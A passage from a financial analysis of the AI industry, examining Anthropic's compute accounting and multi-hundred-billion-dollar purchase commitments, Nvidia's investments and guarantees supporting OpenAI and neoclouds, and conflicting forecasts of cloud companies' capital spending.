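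Resellers' fees don't pay for computing, although much of the money goes to companies that also supply it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic counts the fee as a marketing expense instead of subtracting it from revenue. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense.

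This choice makes serving look more profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had 85 cents of each revenue dollar left after the cost of revenue, but only 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. The choice also raises the ratio of revenue to compute, which would fall from $1.82 to about $1.52 if the $2.7 billion year-over-year increase in fees were subtracted from revenue.

### Bounds on serving and research

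Anthropic does not publish the compute in each line. Tom's Hardware worked out limits for the first half of each year:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

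The first row is the entire cost of revenue, which probably includes things other than chips, such as customer support, so the true figure for serving should be lower. The free-access row is a maximum for a similar reason. Subtracting both maximums from total compute gives the minimum in the last row. By these figures, at least 66 percent went to research and internal use, but the share could have been 70 or 75 percent.

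Even these limits depend on how Anthropic divides the cost of chips that all its workloads share, and the company does not disclose its method. If chips serve customers by day and run experiments at night, for example, Anthropic could calculate the cost of serving customers from the hours they used or from the peak capacity it keeps ready for them.

The expensive short-term capacity creates a similar problem. Suppose that it cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest, and that customers used a third of all chip-hours in the third quarter of 2026. That third happens to be about as much as the short-term capacity supplied. There are at least three defensible ways to charge for it:

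- At the long-term price, serving cost $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue.
- At the average price, it cost $3.3 billion, or 20 percent.
- At the short-term price, it cost $5.0 billion, or 29 percent.

The chips do the same work under all three rules, but the last rule would suit a company that bought the extra chips only because customers wanted more than it could supply. That description reasonably fits Anthropic, which has been short of capacity throughout.

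The split between serving and research also differs from the split between inference and training. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the chips perform inference, but the cost is counted as research and development. This use may be substantial, since Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Reinforcement learning also involves much inference. The research figure does not show how much went into final training runs, which Epoch AI estimates took between 10 and 23 percent of research compute at three other companies.

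OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) questions whether research costs should be counted separately from serving costs. Model versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. Unlike a software company that can sell a finished product for years, Anthropic has to keep developing models to keep its customers. If half of research and development spending counted as a cost of revenue, the share of revenue left after such costs would fall from 85 to 55.5 percent for the first half of 2026. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary, but the calculation is a useful warning against treating 85 percent as the profit margin of a business that could stop doing research.

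### Testing the estimate for Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. It combined three figures:

- Anthropic's own "optimistic" projection, from December 2025, was revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion.
- Training cost $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took to be all research compute.
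- The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, was 40 percent. The other 60 percent of $4.5 billion is $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI took to be inference.

The next table compares these figures with the reported results. Reported expenses are the sum of revenue and the operating loss.

| 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | −2% |
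| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| All other expenses | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion | −45% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.6 billion | −23% |

The compute estimate was close. Part of the missing $0.5 billion may also come from a difference in definition, because free access doesn't clearly fall under either "training" or the cost of serving paying customers. Free access took up to 5 percent of compute in the first half of 2025. At 5 percent of the full-year total, it would account for about $0.37 billion and leave a gap of 2 percent.

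The division between training and inference is harder to check. Anthropic's cost of revenue was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025. A full-year total of $2.7 billion would imply a gross margin of about 51 percent in the second half. That is between the margins of 12 percent in early 2025 and 85 percent in early 2026, so the estimate is plausible, but it could still be off by several hundred million dollars.

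Total expenses were much further off, probably mostly because of differences in definitions. The $5.2 billion loss was EBITDA, a measure of earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Companies often exclude stock-based compensation from this measure too, while the operating loss includes it. Depreciation cannot explain much of the gap, since Anthropic rents most of its machines and spent only $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026. Stock-based compensation could explain more, since it came to $2.2 billion in the same six months, and the gap in non-compute expenses for all of 2025 was $2.4 billion.

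Such exclusions made a large difference in Anthropic's later results. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion, a difference of $5.3 billion. Epoch AI had warned that its figures for Anthropic were somewhat speculative because it didn't know which accounting the press reports used. Treating the $9.7 billion as Anthropic's full expenses would have understated them by almost a quarter, even if every number in the reports was right.

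The accounts also allow a rough check on Epoch AI's count of Anthropic's chips, which was 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first. Dividing by the chip-hours in that quarter gives:

$3.35 billion ÷ (1.19 million × 2,160 hours) ≈ $1.30 per H100-equivalent hour

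Epoch AI's range for the number of chips would put the price between $0.90 and $1.85 per hour. That is below the $2.35 per hour that a one-year H100 contract cost in March 2026, but Anthropic relies heavily on chips from Google and Amazon, and Google's, at least, cost much less for the same arithmetic speed. Anthropic also buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The estimated price is therefore believable. This check would have exposed a chip count that was wrong by a factor of three, but not one that was wrong by 30 percent.

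### Testing the estimate for OpenAI in 2024

The investor documents described earlier put OpenAI's 2024 compute expenses at $5.8 billion ($4 billion for training and research and $1.8 billion for inference), while Epoch AI's figures add up to $6.8 billion. Both totals can be right, because the documents include only one year's share of the cost of research compute. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread that cost over two years. If OpenAI spread it over three, total spending was $7.8 billion.

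That is a range of $2 billion from one set of documents, before allowing for errors in them. The documents date from September, when a quarter of the year was still to come. The Anthropic figures date from December, which helps explain why they were so close.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts allow a looser test of the 2024 estimate of $5.8 billion to $7.8 billion. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, which would put it at $17 billion to $23 billion in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft a little under $17 billion that year. This payment only approximates OpenAI's compute spending, because some of it may have been Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies. The comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate was roughly right, but it can't show whether the correct figure was $5.8 billion or $7.8 billion, especially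 if the growth rate relies on the same 2024 documents.

The payments to Microsoft also put an upper limit on the cost of serving. They made up about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and Microsoft received $17 billion in all, so cost of revenue was at most about $21 billion. That leaves at least $13 billion for research, marketing and everything else. These limits are too wide to show whether OpenAI spent more on serving or on research.

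### Six totals for Anthropic's commitments

A purchase commitment becomes an expense only as the supplier makes the capacity available. During the autumn of 2026, at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments were in circulation:

| Total | Source of the figures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Prospectus, position at the end of June | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
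| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported in September | Deals with six suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | Prospectus, October | $417 billion of agreements signed in 2026, plus planned purchases of Google's chips |
| Up to $750 billion | Draft prospectus, reported in October | A longer list of suppliers, including deals still under negotiation |
| $782–807 billion | Prospectus, October, added up by news outlets | Every deal with a stated amount |
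| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, November | Anthropic's own total of purchase and lease commitments |

The smallest figure, $265.6 billion, is low because it leaves out a whole type of contract, including Anthropic's leases of Google-designed chips through Broadcom, on which the rent comes to about $161.2 billion. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet begun, and adding these gives $587 billion. Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion in further minimum commitments signed after June. Those would bring the total to $832 billion, within 7 percent of the figure in the amended prospectus, though the match is approximate because the categories may overlap.

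Reuters reported the $518 billion total for Anthropic's AI buildout on September 29, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reproduces its account. The six amounts add up to $518.2 billion: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Reuters called this "at least" $518 billion, but the xAI amount was a maximum and Anthropic could largely cancel that deal. Removing xAI and AMD leaves $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the total, which matches the share Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

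The $567 billion figure appeared in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). UA.News, summarizing that article, dates the $417 billion of agreements to the end of 2025. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic made them later. The later date must be right, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about $55 billion in minimum purchases and $50 billion in leases that had not begun. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is Anthropic's estimate for more of Google's chips, to be delivered from 2028 to 2031.

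*Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) added the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, among others. By late October, Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch had both put the upper figure at $807 billion. Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly cautioned that MarketWatch's figure mixed fixed obligations with spending that might never happen. A week later, Anthropic's own total turned out to be 11 percent higher than that figure, probably in part because the prospectus mentioned some deals without describing them.

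Some deals also grew between the draft and the October prospectus. Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The maximum for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

### What Anthropic could cancel

The terms differ so much that a single total tells an investor little about what Anthropic must pay. Tom's Hardware lists them by supplier:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
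|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a similar breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only for a breach or missed delivery or availability targets |
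| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Only if AMD breaches the contract and fails to fix it |

Under its deals with Google and Amazon, which both own stakes in Anthropic, Anthropic owes the minimum even if it leaves the machines idle. The SpaceX deal is the clearest case of a headline figure that overstates the obligation. At full delivery, expected in December 2026, it costs about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would pay roughly $22 billion from December until the contract ended in late June, less than a fifth of the maximum. SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic cannot count on keeping the chips until 2029.

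### From commitments to yearly spending

None of the six totals is one year's spending. The agreements behind the $518 billion run for up to ten years, and spread evenly over ten years, that would be $52 billion a year. The full $518 billion is 13 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

The amended prospectus added a schedule. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September 2026. About $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and the October prospectus placed substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

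| Period | Commitments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| After 2030 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion if spread evenly to 2045 |

Tom's Hardware estimated that the five deals with the largest stated amounts average a combined $103 billion a year. It divided four of them evenly over their terms and counted the SpaceX deal at its full monthly rate. The SpaceX deal, which is the one Anthropic can most easily leave, accounts for $37 billion of the average. Without it, the average would be about $66 billion.

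The $69.8 billion is the best single guide to the coming year, but actual spending could be higher because Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term and may sign new contracts. Payments and expenses can also fall in different periods, and a late data center would delay both.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised money in its stock market listing, so it could pay the next year's commitments without any profit. Its ability to pay in later years depends on growth, because the commitments average $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Dario Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if his growth forecast were off by one year.

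## Nvidia and OpenAI: circular financing and double counting

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and also sell it computing, so part of what they invested comes back to them as revenue. This is usually called circular financing, which means that a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that buys from it, directly or through other companies. The best-known case is Nvidia's support for OpenAI. Between September 2025 and August 2026, news reports put that support at $100 billion, $30 billion, $250 billion and $105 billion. Only the $30 billion and $105 billion figures are for completed deals.

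### From $100 billion to $30 billion

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which normally isn't binding. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centers, and the partnership would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). Some reports treated the money as promised. In *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*, Jacobs described a commitment to invest $10 billion a year for a decade.

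Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged in December 2025 that the deal was still unsigned, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment." Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in a funding round that raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*

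That article also reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the money OpenAI raises is spent mostly on Nvidia's chips. If more than half of the $122 billion were spent that way, Nvidia or the cloud companies buying its chips would receive over $61 billion, at least twice what Nvidia invested. Most of that money would have come from other investors, so the round was only partly circular.

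### The Ohio guarantee

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) adds that Nvidia was considering a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chip purchases. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent that morning.

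The deal Nvidia signed on August 17 was smaller. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion and will be the only supplier of AI chips. It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026).

If the July figure of $250 billion was for the full campus, much of the drop came from covering less of it. The signed guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment out of a planned 8. At the same rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, a guarantee for the full campus would be $198 billion, so the smaller coverage would account for about $93 billion of the $145 billion reduction. Nvidia has an option to support the rest, which could raise its exposure to around $200 billion.

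The terms also changed. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* explains that the signed version is a residual value guarantee, a promise that a building will still be worth a certain amount. Suppose Nvidia guaranteed one of the nine buildings at $12 billion and OpenAI defaults. If the owner can recover only $8 billion by finding a new tenant or selling, Nvidia pays the remaining $4 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease.

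OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*. That promise would be worth little if OpenAI became insolvent, which is one of the events that can trigger the guarantee. The value of the buildings also depends partly on OpenAI, their largest tenant. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen, a data center in rural Ohio would be hard to rent to anyone else.

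Nvidia denies that this is circular financing. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that "OpenAI will pay the lease," and the company compares the guarantee to reserving scarce components from its suppliers. But the guarantee only matters if OpenAI stops paying. Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment for the site with each new generation of chips, so it is supporting a customer that will buy from it.

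### Where the deals stood in early December 2026

| Figure | What it was | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent to invest, September 2025 | Never became a binding commitment |
| $30 billion | Shares in OpenAI, early 2026 | Investment made |
| $250 billion | Guarantee under discussion, July 2026 | Replaced by a smaller one |
| Up to $105 billion | Guarantee for buildings in Ohio, August 2026 | Signed, with nothing paid |

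No guarantee takes effect until its building is ready, and the first building should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins on January 31, 2028. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) explains that even then, a payment would require a default, time for the tenant to fix it, and a check of the claim by Nvidia. The $1.5 billion for SB Energy, however, has already been paid.

Nvidia reported its October-quarter results on November 17, days after Huang's departure, with Kress as interim chief executive. Revenue was $115.8 billion. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) puts the most that Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees at $118 billion:

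- $105 billion for the Ohio campus;
- $9.5 billion for power and computing systems;
- $3.5 billion for the sites of "neoclouds," young cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

Nvidia had another $32 billion in conditional commitments to neoclouds, down from $36 billion three months earlier. Kress stressed that these apply only if the neocloud finds its own financing and delivers working capacity on time. Observer interpreted her remarks as a retreat. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* interpreted them as reassurance. Investors were also reassured and bid up several neoclouds' shares by about 10 percent. The conditions were already in the contracts, so the main change was in tone, although Reuters and the Wall Street Journal described a pause in new revenue-sharing deals.

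### Five ways to finance a customer

A supplier can support a customer in several ways, and each is accounted for differently. The table shows the usual US treatment, simplified.

| Form of support | Supplier's accounts | Customer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, or extra time to pay | Money owed by the customer, with revenue from the equipment on delivery | Debt, with the equipment as capital expenditure |
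| Equity (buying shares) | An investment, whose gains and losses affect profit but not revenue | Cash and new shares, not revenue |
| Guarantee | A liability for the promise's estimated value, with the maximum in the notes | The customer's own loan or lease, usually on better terms |
| Renting capacity back | Revenue from the equipment at once, then rent as an expense over several years | Capital expenditure at once, then revenue over several years |
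| Cloud credits in exchange for shares | An investment at first, then revenue as the customer uses the credits | New shares at first, then a computing expense as it uses the credits |

The last row applies to cloud companies, which can pay for shares with computing instead of cash. No money changes hands, but the cloud company still reports revenue.

Guarantees also carry a different risk from shares, on which a supplier can lose only what it invested. A guarantee can cost the supplier money it has not yet spent, as Viram Shah, head of the investment platform Vested Finance, told Mint. Nvidia disclosed the Ohio guarantee under a heading that includes off-balance-sheet arrangements, The State of AI notes, so someone who looked only at Nvidia's debts would miss most of the $105 billion.

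Renting back is the hardest form to assess. Nvidia agreed that through April 2032 it would buy computing capacity that the neocloud CoreWeave can't sell to others, starting with a $6.3 billion order. Under its newer revenue-sharing deals, Nvidia promises a neocloud a minimum payment for part of its capacity, which helps the neocloud borrow, and receives a share of the neocloud's rental income above that minimum. Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it gets "paid twice," for the hardware and from the rent. But if other customers don't rent the capacity, Nvidia has to pay to use chips it has already counted as sold.

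If a company pays its own customer, American accounting rules generally require it to subtract the payment from revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return. Shares and computing capacity can both qualify. Whether Nvidia's revenue is overstated therefore depends partly on whether it pays a fair price for them, which is hard to judge for shares in a private company or for capacity that no one else has rented.

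The links between companies can also be hard to find. *NVIDIA, The Fourth House*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says the related-party note in CoreWeave's accounts doesn't mention Nvidia, because accounting rules define a related party by its voting influence. But CoreWeave's proxy statement, which gives shareholders information before they vote, has more than a page on the relationship, because securities law requires disclosure for any owner of more than 5 percent.

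### Adding up an invented deal

Suppose a chip maker invests $30 billion in an AI developer. The developer signs a five-year, $30 billion contract with a cloud company, which buys $20 billion of chips from the chip maker to fulfill it. The announced deals total $80 billion, but the only new equipment is the $20 billion of chips.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sum of the announcements | $80 billion |
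| Developer's purchase commitment | $30 billion |
| Cloud company's revenue from the contract | $6 billion a year for five years |
| Cloud company's capital expenditure on chips | $20 billion |
| Chip maker's revenue | $20 billion |
| Money from customers outside the group | None |

Over five years the developer receives $30 billion from the chip maker and spends it all with the cloud company. The cloud company spends $20 billion of that on chips, leaving $10 billion for buildings, electricity, staff and profit. The chip maker is therefore down $10 billion plus the cost of making the chips, but it owns shares in the developer. If the three were a single company, its accounts would show no sales and would record the chips at the cost of making them, which is about $5 billion if the chip maker earns Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent.

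Analysts can avoid double counting by counting at only one point in the chain, using the chip maker's revenue, the cloud company's capital expenditure or the number of chips delivered. None of these measures identifies who ultimately paid. Finding that out would require data on the developer's revenue from its own customers, and in this example the developer might not have any.

If the chip maker guaranteed $30 billion of the developer's debts instead of investing, the announcements would still add up to $80 billion, even though the chip maker had paid nothing.

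Real deals are usually less circular than this one. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). The investment could cover at most half the contract, so Anthropic had to find the rest elsewhere.

The four headline figures for Nvidia and OpenAI add up to $485 billion, but the $30 billion figure replaced the $100 billion one, and the $105 billion figure replaced the $250 billion one. The two remaining figures total $135 billion, but that sum mixes money Nvidia has invested with money it may never have to pay.

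### Two widely repeated figures

In late November 2026 the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar wrote in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* that Nvidia's vendor financing, meaning its support for its own customers, had grown 1,600 percent in three years to just under $700 billion. She mentions a MacroStrategy report just before the figure but does not clearly credit the report for it or explain what the total includes.

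Nvidia's own disclosures don't come close to that amount. The $118 billion of guarantees, the $32 billion of neocloud commitments and a portfolio of shares worth $101 billion in the summer come to about $250 billion. There are at least two ways to get near $700 billion, both of which include things that Nvidia has not lent to customers:

- Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, added up $581 billion of Nvidia's commitments and investments in August. That included $279 billion that Nvidia had promised to its own suppliers, mostly for memory chips. By November these supply commitments had reached $390 billion, which would raise the total to $692 billion.
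- In August Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Adding the guarantees, the neocloud commitments and the nearly $50 billion that Nvidia had invested in leading AI labs gives about $700 billion. But most of the $500 billion would be other people's money, and the firms still had to raise it.

Either match could be a coincidence. Without a breakdown, the figure is not a usable measure of Nvidia's vendor financing.

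The other figure is that 55.2 percent of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. Liu and Mishra, in *Who's paying whom?*, credit it to "one central bank analysis" without naming the bank or the period, so its origin is unclear. One possible source is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks and published *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper on circular ties between AI companies. But the paper's summary and abstract do not include the number.

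The percentage would be hard to interpret in any case, because it depends on whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as AI firms and whether it measures money or the number of deals. An investment by one AI firm in another is also not necessarily circular, since the second may buy nothing from the first. For comparison, Nvidia supplied about 25 percent of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round.

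### Does the financing inflate demand?

Critics argue that Nvidia's sales would be lower if it did not help its customers pay. The investor Michael Burry called the $500 billion plan a possible "sign of desperation," according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Calls Nvidia’s $500B Wall Street Tie-Up A ‘Sign Of Desperation’*. Jacobs quotes a leaked memo in which Nvidia had insisted that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue."

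That is hard to reconcile with what Kress told investors in August. She expected AI labs that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year. Nvidia's revenue should be around $425 billion this fiscal year, and in August it forecast growth of about 70 percent for the next. That would bring next year's revenue to about $720 billion, a quarter of which is $180 billion. Some of these labs would have bought chips without Nvidia's support, but probably fewer or later, because, according to Kress, they are growing faster than their credit allows.

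The money that customers owe Nvidia has grown too. It had equaled about 45 days of sales for two years, then rose to 60 days in July, and Tunguz suggested watching whether it kept rising. In October customers owed $81 billion, which works out to about 64 days of sales. Nvidia attributed the July increase to longer payment terms for large customers with good credit, though heavy shipments late in a quarter would have a similar effect. Nvidia has said that it is "not making loans" to neoclouds, but giving customers longer to pay is also a form of credit.

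Nvidia's main reply is that it can't make enough chips. In August Kress said that she expected supply to limit sales at least through January 2028, and that customers' forecasts implied faster growth than Nvidia could deliver. Rising rents for its chips support her account. In November she reported that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that the rent for a B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). Independent rental data also show large increases for the H100 in 2026.

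Those rents are good evidence that the chips are in use, but weaker evidence that the demand will last. Chips would also be scarce if investors were giving AI companies more money than their customers would. Nvidia estimates that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that about 70 percent of such funding goes on computing. Kress offered this as a sign of healthy demand, but on these figures investors would be paying for about $280 billion of computing.

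A better test is whether the labs' own customers cover the cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times its compute bill. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion covered less than half of its costs. Its existing and planned commitments through 2030 come to 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia values 16 gigawatts at roughly $600 billion, so 12 would be worth about $450 billion. OpenAI can spread that cost over many years, but its revenue still has to grow enormously. Liu and Mishra cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had suggested.

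Most of Nvidia's sales go to customers that do not need its financing. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But these companies rent many of their chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so their sales depend on the same labs. Nvidia's revenue from other data center customers, including neoclouds, also grew faster over the year, by 195 percent compared with 71 percent for the largest cloud companies.

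### Cisco, Lucent and linked failures

Around 2000, telecommunications equipment makers such as Cisco and Lucent lent money to young internet and telephone companies that bought their products. Many of these customers ordered more than they needed. Foroohar explains that when they could not repay, Cisco cut back its lending, which reduced orders further.

Foroohar compares Nvidia's supposed $700 billion with Cisco's $1.3 billion of customer financing in March 2001. Nvidia's figure is more than 500 times as large, partly because Nvidia is a larger company. Cisco's financing was about 6 percent of its annual sales of roughly $22 billion. Nvidia's $150 billion of guarantees and neocloud commitments is about 32 percent of its annualized sales. That is still five times Cisco's share, but Cisco had already extended its credit, and Nvidia may never have to pay most of the $150 billion.

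Nvidia's defenders point out that its chips are real and running, which separates these deals from sham sales. Lucent's equipment and the fiber that telecommunications companies buried were also real, but there were too few paying customers. Liu and Mishra add that the fiber lasted for decades, whereas the newest AI chips may be useful for only a few years. The Ohio guarantee is safer than a guarantee for the chips would be, because it covers land, power and buildings, which should outlast several generations of chips.

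A greater concern is that Nvidia's losses would come at the same time. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a major customer and much of its $30 billion stake, and it might also have to pay under the guarantees if they had taken effect. If the buildings then brought in only 70 percent of their guaranteed value, a full $105 billion guarantee would cost Nvidia $31.5 billion. Nvidia could afford this at current profits, since it generated $43.8 billion of free cash flow (cash left after running and investing in the business) in the October quarter. It would be harder to afford if OpenAI failed because of a general fall in demand for AI.

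*The AI investment race* uses a model to estimate that competition for a few dominant positions leads companies to invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. It also finds that one company's failure could spread to others through their financial ties. The estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. In its 2026 annual report, the BIS warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as much as the 2008 crisis did, and that circular deals risk "the same asset being pledged multiple times" (The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026)).

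Foroohar is less worried about the banks. She argues that vendor financing has made booms and busts larger but has rarely caused a full financial crisis, and that the biggest banks have taken fewer risks since 2008. The risk will depend largely on how the $500 billion plan is financed. Huang wrote that Nvidia may support up to 25 percent of a project. If it supported 25 percent of the full $500 billion, its exposure would rise by $125 billion, more than doubling its current guarantees, and outside lenders and investors would bear the rest of the risk.

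## Cloud companies' capital spending: rival totals and missed forecasts

A few large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, buy most AI chips and record them as capital expenditure. Five of them accounted for 30 percent of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2025, and analysts expect their share to reach 52 percent by 2028, according to S&P Global (2026).

Forecasts for 2027 range from just over $1 trillion to $2.4 trillion, mostly because each total includes different spending. The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $2.4 trillion on AI infrastructure, as Business Standard reported in November 2026. Another research firm, TrendForce, expects nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Financial analysts expected just over $1 trillion from five companies,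 according to an August analysis by Barron's that Mint carried.

### What each total includes

Gartner's total covers all buyers and a lot of equipment that never enters a data center. In May, Gartner (2026) defined AI infrastructure as rented AI computing, AI servers, networks, AI chips and devices. The devices are evidently phones and personal computers with AI features. Computertrends' *Poptávka po AI žene IT výdaje do nevídaných výšin* reproduces a September 2025 table in which Gartner still listed these separately. They made up $538 billion, or 46 percent, of the $1.17 trillion of hardware and rented computing forecast for 2026. Gartner has since merged the lines, and in January Gartner (2026) published a merged total of $965 billion for 2025. That is close to the sum of the old lines with phones and PCs ($884 billion) and almost twice the sum without them ($495 billion), which suggests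 the merged total includes them.

Gartner may also count some chips more than once. A chip maker sells a chip to a server maker, the server maker sells the server to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents it out. Gartner's old table had a line for each of these sales, so unless Gartner subtracts the overlap, the same chip could count three times.

Another Gartner forecast implies that at least $660 billion of the $2.4 trillion AI total lies outside data centers. For 2027, IT-Online's *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (2026) gives $1.37 trillion for data center equipment and $367 billion for rented infrastructure, a total of $1.73 trillion that includes non-AI spending.

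Gartner and TrendForce have similar forecasts for 2027 spending on AI servers alone, at $957 billion and almost $920 billion respectively. TrendForce also forecasts $957 billion for 2026, but that figure covers all capital spending by the nine cloud companies.

Those nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Barron's counted only the five American companies, at $799 billion for 2026, which is $158 billion less than TrendForce's total. TrendForce expects its total to grow by 60 percent in 2027. If the $158 billion difference grows at the same rate, it will be about $250 billion, and TrendForce's forecast for the five would be almost $1.3 trillion. That is still perhaps a quarter of a trillion dollars more than the analysts' total, which implies growth of not much more than 25 percent. TrendForce made its forecast two months later.

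S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies. The sixth is SpaceX, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Subtracting that from $1.3 trillion leaves about $1.02 trillion, almost the same as the analysts' figure, though S&P may have assumed a different amount for SpaceX.

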